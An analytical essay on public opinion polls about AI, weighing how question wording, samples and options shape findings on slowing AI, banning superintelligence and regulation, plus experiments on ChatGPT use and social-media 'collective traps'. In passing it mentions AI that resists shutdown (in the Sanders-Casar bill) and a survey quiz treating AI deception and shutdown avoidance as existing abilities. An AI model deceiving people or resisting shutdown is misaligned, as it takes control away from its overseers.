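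The choice of answers offered can greatly change a poll's result. In a roundup of 2023 polls by the research group AI Impacts, support for slowing AI ranged from 33% to 82%. When the consultancy Public First included the option of continuing at around the same pace, 39% chose it, while 33% chose slowing down and 11% chose speeding up. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, worked with YouGov on a poll that gave people brief arguments and then asked them to choose between going "slowly and deliberately" and speeding up, and 82% chose to go slowly. Someone content with the pace in 2023 could easily have picked that answer too.

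A Fox News poll from December 2025 has the same weakness, because hardly anyone is against being careful. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. AP-NORC, Pew and Blue Rose let people say that the pace was about right, and all three still found that majorities thought it was too fast. Opinion has probably hardened since 2023, although the comparison is imperfect because Public First asked what should happen and the later polls asked how the pace seemed.

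### Superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

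The following week Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. The results came out a day after Coxon resigned, so most of the interviews presumably took place before his warning.

The 68% figure is support for a package, so someone who wanted the pause but not the permanent ban, or the reverse, had to accept or reject both. The bill also targets programs that can both surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. Few people would defend a machine that resists shutdown, but some of the 68% might accept a superintelligence that reliably obeyed, so a ban that included obedient systems would probably get less support.

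At the end of September, the public affairs and communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters using a more neutral definition, which described superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. In that survey, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

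This question has a different problem, because it is about companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A voter who shares that distrust might oppose superintelligence from OpenAI but accept it from an international public project. People can also oppose what companies do without wanting to make it illegal. Even so, two pollsters using different definitions and questions both found majorities against, and I would be surprised if a careful question found most Americans in favour of building superintelligence soon.

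Conditional restrictions get the largest majorities. In June 2026, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, and 8% disagreed, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Respondents could agree with this without taking a position on what should happen once a company has shown control. The statement that Prince Harry signed is also conditional.

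People may fear human misuse of AI more than superintelligence. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, against 33% who were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. People who worry most about misuse have more reason to want rules for current models than a ban on future ones.

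### Regulation against a ban

The AI Policy Institute's June survey is useful because it put regulation and a ban up against each other. It questioned 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June, and wrote the questions itself. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives their exact wording. Respondents chose between pairs of these three policies:

- **No regulation:** AI systems face no requirements, and users carry all the responsibility for illegal activity.
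- **Guardrails:** companies must build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including protection against bioweapons and against AI evading human control.
- **Ban:** building systems more powerful than today's is illegal for the time being, until more research proves that they would be safe.

| Pairing | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
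| Guardrails or a ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 20% |

The three results fit one ranking, with guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last. The ban got 63% against no regulation but only 21% against guardrails, so at least 42% of voters chose it over no regulation but not over guardrails. Support for a local ban on data centres followed the same pattern in the survey, at 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules and 38% when it was data centres with guardrails.

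Like usage data, then, poll answers show a preference only among the options on offer. When a pollster asks whether voters support or oppose a bill, each respondent has to imagine the alternative. Congress has passed no AI law, so many of Data for Progress's respondents probably compared the Sanders-Casar proposal with no rules at all. The proposal's 68% support is close to the 63% the ban received against no rules, and to the just under two-thirds of adults who backed an immediate pause in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The bill might have lost if the poll had offered mandatory standards as the alternative.

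A permanent prohibition on superintelligence alone might have polled better than the AI Policy Institute's ban, which would also cover the next ordinary upgrade to ChatGPT. Someone who chose guardrails because they found that ban too sweeping could still want the narrower prohibition.

The 78% for guardrails over no regulation comes from a one-sided question. The AI Policy Institute says it pairs each option with its strongest objection, but it didn't do so in these three questions. The guardrails option mentions bioweapons and loss of control, while the no-regulation option mentions no benefits, such as quicker medical research. Other questions in the survey do give both sides. After reading that critics expected government testing to slow American AI development, 59% supported the testing and 23% opposed it. After a warning about red tape, 65% supported a formal safety review before release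 and 19% opposed it. These are better estimates of support for regulation, and in both, supporters still outnumber opponents by well over two to one.

The sample is another weakness, because the respondents had volunteered for online panels. Max Roser, founder of Our World in Data, excluded all such polls from a comparison he published in November. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives what he calls an appalling example. An opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew found 3% when it put the same question to its randomly recruited panel.

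In 2023 the AI Policy Institute tested its method by having YouGov repeat some of its questions, and the results were close. But YouGov also polls people who sign themselves up, so the two could share a bias. The institute found that concern about AI rises steeply with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. That looks odd beside Pew's finding that under-30s were the most pessimistic age group about AI's effect on society. The questions differ, but I would not rely on opt-in polls for what young people think.

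Polls with random samples clearly show that people want regulation. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows down development, and 9% against. In an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. The question about safety standards treats slower development as a drawback, but most Americans think AI is moving too fast and see slowing down as a benefit, so the 86% doesn't show what they would give up for safety.

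A more serious drawback of slowing AI is that the United States could fall behind China. In 2025 Gallup found that 79% of Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, which would be hard to achieve if it slowed down alone. When pollsters raise this conflict, most people still choose safety. The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, found that roughly two-thirds wanted the government to regulate AI even if that slowed American development compared with China's, according to a news article reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. But agreements with other countries are less popular than rules at home. After hearing that China might carry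 on without restrictions, 55% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute supported shared international standards and 26% opposed them.

The Searchlight and AI Policy Institute polls also had different results on bans. In both, people preferred regulation to a ban by a wide margin, 62% to 18% in Searchlight's case. But when Searchlight offered only a ban or unregulated development, 30% chose the ban and 34% chose unregulated development, whereas the ban won by 46 points in the AI Policy Institute's poll. The most likely reason is that the polls described the ban differently. Searchlight's was on further research, while the AI Policy Institute's was temporary and included a way to end it. The polls were also taken several months apart.

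### General attitudes and favourable results

Roser's comparison of five surveys with random samples shows how much the wording affects general opinions of AI. The surveys came from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. When Pew asked in June 2026 whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the answer in between. Gallup also found 9% on the positive side. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm.

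The positive share was nearly four times as large in one poll as in another, and much of the difference probably comes from whether people could choose a middle answer. Many who choose it are evidently not hostile. But in all five surveys, more people were negative than positive. In the Ipsos survey, for example, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. Roser also notes that Pew's ratio of concerned to excited people has risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one, though Pew introduced the question differently in 2021.

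Some results are more favourable. Blue Rose Research asked whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about the "future development" of AI, and 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. But on another question in the same slides, about AI's long-term impact on society, only 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. People may have taken "future development" to mean whether the technology will keep improving, and someone worried about AI can also expect that. And 69% expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful, while 17% expected it to be mostly beneficial.

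In a July poll by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits, so at most about half could have agreed, and probably fewer did. More than a third (35.6%) thought that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible *not* to create AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 46% of Americans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in August 2026. Republicans (56%) were more confident than Democrats (44%), the reverse of late 2024. Yet 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, so confidence in AI evidently doesn't stop people from wanting strict rules for it.

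The best argument for discounting all these polls is that AI is a low priority. It came last of 13 issues in the poll for Bores's group and 29th of 39 in Blue Rose's, although it had risen faster than any other issue over the past year. Someone who wants AI slowed but ranks the issue below a dozen others might not give up much for it, and could change their mind once a campaign began. Politicians can therefore ignore the majority with less risk than you would expect from the percentages, though a low priority doesn't turn opposition into support.

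### What most respondents reject

Respondents reject unregulated development most clearly. Only 8% chose it over guardrails and 9% opposed independent safety standards, though support for it reached 34% in Searchlight's poll, where the alternative was an unattractive ban. Respondents object less strongly to the present pace, which 64% called too fast and 35% were content with or wanted to speed up. Opinion on AI in everyday life, which includes everything from deepfakes to software that screens job applicants, is closer, at 53% to 34% in Quinnipiac's September poll. Pew found that six times as many people said chatbots helped their productivity as said chatbots harmed it.

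These polls surveyed Americans, but most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users live elsewhere. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful, which suggests that opposition may well be weaker in much of the world.

Americans who chose the ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll could keep the ChatGPT they have but would give up later improvements, which the question did not mention.

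## What people who use AI say in surveys

Separate figures for AI use and opinion leave some doubt about whether the users and the opponents are the same people. A few recent surveys remove that doubt by recording both use and opinion for each respondent.

The best of these surveys is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It covers 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel, who responded between 16 June and 19 July 2026. The centre asked how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month. Heavy users had done so many times or almost every day, light users between once and a few times, and non-users not at all.

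| | Heavy users | Light users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 34% | 45% | 21% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 63% | 70% | 71% |
| Government has done about the right amount | 29% | 21% | 15% |
| Government has done too much | 6% | 8% | 13% |
| AI will be good for the US over the next 10 years | 29% | 14% | 9% |
| AI will be bad for the US over the next 10 years | 29% | 40% | 54% |
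| Oppose new data centres in their area | 60% | 60% | 64% |

Most people in every group think the government has done too little. Heavy users are eight points less likely than non-users to think so, but the sample had only 253 non-users, so the gap could be due to chance. Only about a third of heavy users are content with the few rules AI companies face, so using AI does not imply being content with how those companies are developing it.

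Oddly, non-users are the most likely to say that the government has regulated AI too much. An earlier wave of the survey may help explain this. In the spring edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in February and March, 12% of people who expected AI to be very bad for the country said the government had regulated it too much, compared with 4% of those who expected it to be very good. Some of the pessimists probably distrust anything the government does, and others may have misread the question.

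### How far users and opponents overlap

Multiplying each group's size by its share of "too little" answers gives the overlap:

- heavy users: 34% × 63% = 21.4% of adults
- light users: 45% × 70% = 31.5% of adults
- non-users: 21% × 71% = 14.9% of adults

Overall, 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. About 53% of adults thought this and had also used AI in the past month, so users made up 78% of the people who held this view. Users were 79% of all adults, so people who wanted more regulation were about as likely to use AI as adults overall.

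How much people use AI is a much better guide to how they feel about it than to whether they want more regulation. Heavy users split evenly on whether AI will be good or bad for the country, while non-users expect harm by six to one, a gap far too large to be chance. Political party shows the opposite pattern, and it predicts support for more regulation better than AI use does. Democrats and Republicans are about equally likely to be heavy users (33% and 34%), and Democrats are only five points more likely to expect a bad effect, but 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans think the government has done too little.

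Heavy users are more optimistic than non-users about AI's effects on education and medical research, but not on jobs or privacy. Among heavy users, 44% expect AI to be good for education and 31% expect it to be bad, compared with 14% and 49% of non-users. In the spring, 72% of heavy users and 31% of non-users expected benefits for medical research. But 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expect AI to be bad for jobs, and 69% and 68% expect it to be bad for privacy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center said that heavy users' optimism "disappears when we ask about privacy, about jobs". One plausible reason is that people can choose how they use a chatbot to study, but not how employers and data brokers use AI.

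Opposition to local data centres is nearly the same in all three groups, although heavy users rely on data centres the most. It rose by about 12 points in every group between the two waves. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* reports that broader views of AI were stable over the same months, so people seem to have reacted to something about the buildings themselves. Heavy users' opposition to data centres is therefore weaker evidence that they oppose AI than it looks, because people can use a service often and still object to having its facilities near their homes.

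Many people who are enthusiastic about AI also want more regulation. In the spring, 43% of those who expected AI to be very good for the country said the government had done too little, as did 47% of those who expected it to be somewhat good. These groups were small, at 84 and 154 people, but Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* also found that a majority of people with a favourable view of AI want more regulation.

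However, people who answered "too little" could want anything from age checks on companion chatbots to a ban on superintelligence. Annenberg's figures refute the idea that users are content with the present rules, but they don't measure what users think of the labs' long-term plans.

### What users think of superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey that asked about those plans directly. The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), describes superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents read that such systems could improve themselves and outmanoeuvre human organisations, that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. They also read that many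 researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

Bryson Gillette then sorted people by how they thought companies should proceed. It called people "not bought in" if they thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after someone had confirmed it was safe and controllable. It called them "bought in" if they thought development should go through normal business processes or happen as quickly as possible. It classed another 16% as ambiguous.

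| | Not bought in | Bought in |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 64% | 16% |
| Use of AI tools | 27% have never used them | 42% use them daily |
| Sex | 55% women | 66% men |
| Age | 45% are 55 or over | 39% are under 35 |
| Work | | 22% work in tech |

The 16% comes closest to measuring how many people accept the companies' plans, and it is much smaller than the share who use chatbots. These people are also unusually keen users, as the industry's argument would predict.

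The people who are not bought in are a bigger problem for the industry's argument. Of this group, 27% have never used AI tools, so 73% have, which is about 47% of all adults. Many of them may have tried ChatGPT only once, so regular use is a better measure. In the survey, 46% of adults used AI tools at least weekly. Even if everyone who was bought in was a weekly user, they would make up only 16 of those 46 percentage points. At least 65% of weekly users therefore did not endorse developing superhuman AI on the companies' current terms, though some of them were ambiguous or unsure.

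Of the 64% who were "not bought in", 30 points were people who thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and the other 34 were people who would accept it once somebody had confirmed that it was safe. The second position is close to what the labs say they intend, although people may disagree about who should confirm safety.

The survey also asked how far people supported each of several approaches to advanced AI. Among daily users, 39% supported unrestricted development. Only people who work on AI (52%) and people who rate their own knowledge as advanced or expert (46%) were clearly more supportive. But the three approaches most popular with daily users all involved regulation: rules like those for software, rules like those for pharmaceuticals, and slow, heavily regulated development.

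People could support more than one approach, so some daily users probably supported both unrestricted development and regulation. This is a reason for caution about the 39% figure. When adults had to choose one view of how fast development should go, only 5% picked "as quickly as possible".

Still, regular AI use seems to go with preferring rules to a pause, and with preferring lighter rules. Daily users' top choice was to regulate AI like software, most of which reaches the public without anyone's permission. An immediate pause until AI is proven safe was the second choice among people who had never used AI or had used it once or twice, but it was not in the daily users' top three.

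The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) concludes that there is a "clear disconnect" between the companies' mission and the public's wishes, but leaves out the figure for daily users. The institute did publish the full results, including those that don't help its case. The data are also more than a year old. Many people have become regular users since, and they may be less keen than the daily users of 2025. A new survey might therefore find less support among daily users for unrestricted development, or more if people have come to rely on AI.

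### Whether users know better

Bryson Gillette quizzed people on what AI can already do, which tests an argument a defender of the industry could make, that daily users' opinions deserve more weight because they are better informed. Of the people with high scores, 72% did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those with low scores. High scorers used AI about as much as other adults. Frequent users and self-described experts tended to have views similar to those of low scorers, supporting regulation but being more open to a role for tech companies.

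The quiz is not neutral, though, because some questions asked whether AI can already deceive people or act to avoid being shut down, and the correct answer was yes. People who follow news about AI's dangers would do well on those questions and would also be more likely to oppose superhuman AI.

Rutgers University researchers found a similar gap between experience and knowledge. In July 2026 they asked 5,154 adults whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right and adults as a whole got 48%, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of all adults. If the statements were simply true or false, both groups would have scored about the same by guessing.

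Daily users' opinions still have value, because they know better than anyone whether a chatbot helps them, and a test of facts about AI would not measure that. But knowing this gives no reason to trust their judgment of AI policy more than other people's.

### What daily users object to

The Rutgers researchers also found that half of adults, and 48% of daily users, were worried about AI. Most adults (59%) wanted strict regulation because of the risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The researchers recruited people through a market research company and did not sample at random, so the similarity between the two figures for worry matters more than the exact percentages, which are less reliable than Annenberg's.

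People were most hostile to AI making decisions about them. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a university place, parole or earlier medical treatment. For each decision, 45% to 54% thought AI should play no part. Similarly, more than 73% of the 2,122 adults Johns Hopkins University surveyed in spring 2026 wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices, according to Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support?*. Christopher Honey, a neuroscientist who worked on the poll, was surprised that daily users and people with positive views of AI also wanted regulation.

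Opposition to AI among people who use it is less surprising if they distinguish between the AI they use and the AI that others use on them. A job applicant can ignore ChatGPT's advice on an application, but can't ignore the employer's AI that screens it. Using ChatGPT doesn't show whether the applicant accepts AI screening, and the law could restrict screening without restricting ChatGPT.

Some people don't even choose the AI they use. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Using AI because it is expected shows less of a preference than using it because it is useful or convenient.

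Some users have mixed feelings about their own use. Rainie and Anderson report that 51% of users feel at least some of the time that they are being lazy or taking easy shortcuts, and 39% think they are becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers. Most also said AI had helped them, for example by teaching them something new. A person can benefit from a product and still wish they used it less, but a count of users would show only that they use it.

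The best evidence against this picture comes from Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). The survey asked whose judgment people would trust more on AI regulation, an AI company's chief executive or their member of Congress. Among all adults, 34% chose Congress, 26% chose the chief executive, and 40% were not sure. Among daily users, 44% chose the chief executive and 34% chose Congress. Many daily users would therefore rather leave the rules to the companies than to Congress.

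However, daily users were just as likely as other people to choose their member of Congress. The chief executive's lead came from people who would otherwise have been unsure. The question also offered only two options, both unpopular. The Bryson Gillette survey offered more, and adults overall put international scientific organisations and government regulators ahead of the companies.

### A button to stop AI

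In December 2025 CloudResearch, a company that runs online surveys, asked 1,008 Americans whether they would press a button that would "permanently stop all AI development". According to Fischman's *The AI Paradox*, 39% said they would press it or seriously consider it. Only 2% of the sample had never used AI, so at least 37% had used AI and gave one of these answers. Since 78% used AI at least weekly, at least 17% of the sample were weekly users who did so.

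The button is far more drastic than any proposal in Congress, since it would permanently stop work on every kind of AI. This makes 39% look high. But people who would "seriously consider" pressing the button might not press it, and because it was imaginary, their answers had no consequences. CloudResearch also recruited people through its own platform, did not weight the results, and used an AI to interview them, so people who dislike AI may have stayed away.

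Among the same people, 74% were only slightly afraid of AI or not afraid at all, and 45% thought it would make their future better, while 17% thought it would make it worse. Those who distrusted AI talked mostly about misinformation. Some of the 39% may therefore object to AI more because it is unreliable and run by companies they dislike than because they fear a catastrophe.

Nearly a quarter gave AI's mistakes as a reason not to fear it. One person said it couldn't give correct directions for a cheesecake, so "it definitely can't take over the world". That person was judging a chatbot they used in December 2025. It would be rash to treat their calm as acceptance of superintelligence, which by definition would not make such mistakes.

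Another participant explained why they used AI despite their doubts: "It's happening anyway, so who cares?" This is similar to the reasoning of Hume's passenger, who stays on the ship because it has already sailed. CloudResearch doesn't say how many other participants felt the same.

### The worried West

Americans may not be typical. Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, which sells Copilot, interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026. Diego-Rosell (2026) concludes in Gallup's report, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, that optimism about AI outweighs concern across these countries, but that people in Western countries express high levels of worry.

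In 34 of the 37 countries, more people felt positive about AI than negative. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that most people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives in 25 countries, but to be good for their country in only 18. The gap between what people expect AI to do for them and for others is therefore not limited to the United States.

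Gallup called the combination of heavy use and high anxiety the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026, in Russian) reports the figures. Of Americans who had heard of AI, 74% said that it worried them, the highest share of any country in the study. The Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%), the United Kingdom (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%) followed. An average of 29% of people in these seven countries use AI daily, compared with 17% in the other 30.

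It would be easy to conclude that using AI makes people anxious. But within countries the pattern runs the other way:

| Share worried about AI | Daily users | Less frequent users | Never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Canada | 54% | 72% | 69% |

Daily users are the least worried in both countries, though occasional users worry more than people who have never tried AI. Not every country with many daily users is worried. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports that 46% of people in Singapore use AI every day, the highest share in the study. Among people there who know about AI, 77% think it will help the country, compared with 36% in the United States. Something other than use, such as news coverage, job security or trust in government, must explain why Americans worry more than Singaporeans.

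American daily users fit the industry's claim least well. They have more experience with AI than almost anyone, and most have chosen to keep using it, yet two-thirds say it worries them. Being worried about AI does not necessarily mean opposing it, and the same people may also feel curious or hopeful.

Gallup had good evidence that people have mixed feelings about AI. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes 48 interviews that Gallup used to test its questions in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. When asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, many participants refused to choose. One South African proudly called ChatGPT the 15th employee of his company, but he also worried about jobs in his country and said of AI, "This thing is gonna kill us". The industry would count him as a satisfied customer, and he may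 well be one. A British participant wasn't worried for themselves, but was worried about jobs for people early in their careers.

Gallup asked about each feeling separately. Google's global survey had people choose between excitement and concern, and found that 86% of people who use AI a lot were more excited, compared with 29% of non-users. Google sells AI, but the two-answer format probably matters more here than its commercial interests. Under that format, a person who is 70% hopeful and 30% worried, as one Indian participant told Gallup she was, counts as simply excited.

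### Whether use warms people to AI

In most of these surveys, people who use AI more have a better opinion of it. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who already like AI may be more inclined to use it. Either explanation would produce the same survey results.

A poll can find that heavy users like AI much more than other people do even if using it changes nobody's opinion. Suppose that 20 people in 100 like AI and 80 don't. If 70% of those who like it become heavy users, and 25% of the others do too, perhaps because their jobs require it, there are 14 heavy users who like AI and 20 who don't. That makes 34 in total, the same share as in Annenberg's survey, and 41% of them like AI, compared with 9% of everyone else.

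Suppose instead that 9% of people like AI before they try it, and that heavy use wins over about a third of the rest. A pollster would find the same gap in both cases, but if more people became heavy users, opinion would improve only in the second. Pablo Diego-Rosell, who wrote Gallup's report, told Gault that causality is the "biggest unanswered question" in the study.

Nearly 80% of CloudResearch's participants said that good experiences with AI were a reason not to be afraid of it. But a 36-year-old man said that each confident mistake he caught a chatbot making added "another small layer of doubt". People are not very good at knowing why they hold their opinions, so these accounts are weak evidence of how using AI affects their views.

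Other differences between users and non-users, such as age, can also distort the comparison, and not always in the industry's favour. In Annenberg's survey, 37% of adults under 30 are heavy users, compared with 21% of those aged 65 and over, but 47% of the younger group expect AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of the older group. Pew Research Center (2026) also found younger adults deeply sceptical. The gap between heavy users and non-users might therefore be larger among people of the same age than in the overall figures.

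Even if using AI makes people like it more, overall opinion has not improved. Rutgers researchers found that the share of American adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% between late 2024 and August 2026. Over the same period, confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46%, and the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) similarly found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then slipped while use kept rising. Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026), written for Navigator Research, reports that AI's favourability fell sharply between December and September.

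These trends don't prove that use has no effect. News about layoffs and the risk of extinction may have lowered people's opinion of AI more than using it raised it. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both waves, so it could check whether those who started using AI more in between also became more positive about it. That would rule out fixed differences such as age, but not the possibility that people used AI more because they already liked it more. Ruling that out would take an experiment that assigns people to use AI at random.

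Suppose the industry is right that using AI makes people view it more favorably, and that heavy use accounts for all of the difference between heavy users and other adults in Annenberg's figures. If every adult became a heavy user and took on heavy users' current views, the share expecting AI to be good for the country would rise from 18% to 29%, and the share expecting it to be bad would fall from 39% to 29%. The share who think the government has done too little to regulate AI would fall from 68% to 63%.

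The true effect could be larger, because people don't report their use very accurately, which tends to make differences between groups look smaller. Even if the gap between heavy users and non-users were 16 points instead of eight, about 55% of a nation of heavy users would say the government had done too little.

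## Experiments comparing private choice with choice for everyone

To find out whether using AI changes people's opinion of it, researchers have to decide at random who uses it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) did this in *Rage Against the Machine?*, with 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. Everybody did three short tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to, then asked both groups about AI and politics.

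People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that AI products do more good than harm. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. The median participant finished the whole survey in 28 minutes, so even brief use can make people view AI more favorably, as the industry assumes.

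The researchers asked their questions straight after the tasks, so the effect may have faded within days. The effect is also fairly small. Even a 10-point fall from the 68% in Annenberg's survey would leave a majority wanting more regulation, though the two surveys asked different questions in different countries. The three tasks also gave no evidence about whether AI threatens humanity. People who changed their minds on that were presumably generalising from their experience with a helpful assistant, the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

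On average, using ChatGPT did not change how much people feared for their own jobs. But it increased support for government-provided training, and people in the ChatGPT group placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these participants expected to gain from AI themselves but thought other people would lose. This explanation is tentative, because the researchers had predicted that using AI would make people more afraid, and the increased support for training came entirely from men. They also discuss a Spanish experiment in which reading about the risks of new technology made people keener to slow it down. So what people have just seen can move their opinions about technology in either direction.

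Participants in these experiments gave opinions and did not have to choose for anyone else. In a study of social media, participants could make choices for other people.

### Pricing TikTok and Instagram twice

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether a popular product can be a collective trap. In the summer of 2023 they recruited students from 365 American universities through the student survey company College Pulse. Their main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, who answered three questions about giving up the platform for four weeks.

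The first question was how much students would need to be paid to deactivate their own account while everybody else kept theirs. To make the answers count, the researchers said that they would pick one student at each university at random and that a computer would draw a sum of money. If the sum was more than the student had asked for, she would receive all of it for deactivating. Otherwise, she would keep her account and receive nothing. Under these rules, students do best by answering honestly. A student who would leave TikTok for $60 but asks for $100 misses out if the computer draws $80. If she asks for $30, she could end up leaving for $40, which is less than she wants.

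Students chose between keeping their account and taking a particular sum of money. The sum rose or fell with each answer until the researchers knew, to within $20, the smallest amount each student would accept, up to a limit of $200.

For the second question, the students had to imagine that the researchers had asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate for money too. For the third, they chose whether all participating students, including themselves, would deactivate or keep their accounts. The researchers said they would pay the others just enough to make up for the loss, so a student could choose deactivation without making her classmates worse off. Those who chose it then had to say whether they still would if they could have $20, $100 or some other sum for leaving things as they were. A student who turned down $100 was in effect paying that much to have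 all the participants off TikTok. If she then logged back in, the study would end for everybody and she would get nothing.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if other students are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average value of everyone leaving | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share who would have everyone leave, without being paid | 60% | 46% |
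| Share who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

Economists usually value a product by having people choose only for themselves, and they have valued generative AI this way too. By this method, TikTok is worth $55 a month to the average user, but its value is negative when the same people choose for everyone.

The figures also give a minimum for how many students were in a trap. On TikTok, 92% of users wanted payment to leave by themselves, and 60% would have chosen for everyone to leave without payment, so at least 52% were in both groups. On Instagram, the figures were 86% and 46%, so at least 32% were in a trap. All of these students would count as satisfied customers in the platforms' user numbers.

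The evidence on Instagram is weaker. On average, users would pay to be rid of it, but the median user would want $10 to give it up. Most users were therefore not in a trap, and the average reflects a minority who strongly wanted it gone.

Users who wanted a world without the platform most often said they still used it for fear of missing out. This reason was given by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. For TikTok, 33% also mentioned addiction. People who stay off a platform can suffer from it too. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83% wanted other students to leave it, and on average they would have paid $65 for that to happen.

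Most users wanted to be paid to quit even when they imagined that their classmates had been asked to quit too. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, because each student does better by staying on, whatever the others do. An unenforceable pledge to quit together would therefore probably fail. If chatbots work the same way, few people would join a boycott of ChatGPT, even if many wanted it to succeed.

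### Doubts about the trap

The participants were students, mostly women. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users whom the researchers approached agreed to take part, and people who are fed up with a platform are probably more willing to join a study about leaving it. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who took part would have preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused. The study therefore probably exaggerates how common the trap is among students, though 39% is still a large minority.

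A more serious problem is that the third choice was less real than the first. The researchers said they would deactivate a whole campus only if they recruited more than two-thirds of its students. They never reached that share and were never likely to, because on average only 7% of undergraduates at these universities belonged to College Pulse. The researchers concede that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception". Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of a campus-wide deactivation at 45% on average, so most evidently took it seriously. Those who thought it more likely were no less willing to have everyone leave, which is somewhat reassuring. But students could still choose a campus without TikTok while knowing that it might well never happen, which makes the third question more like a poll.

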